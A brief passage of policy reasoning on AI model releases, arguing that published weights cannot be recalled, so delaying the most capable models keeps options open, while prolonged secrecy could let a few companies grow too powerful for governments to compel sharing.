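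A government can't recall published weights, so it can change course only on future models. That is a good reason to delay publishing the most capable models, which can always be released later, while leaving weaker ones open. But secrecy can also become hard to reverse, because a few companies that kept the best models to themselves for long enough might become too powerful for any government to make them share.
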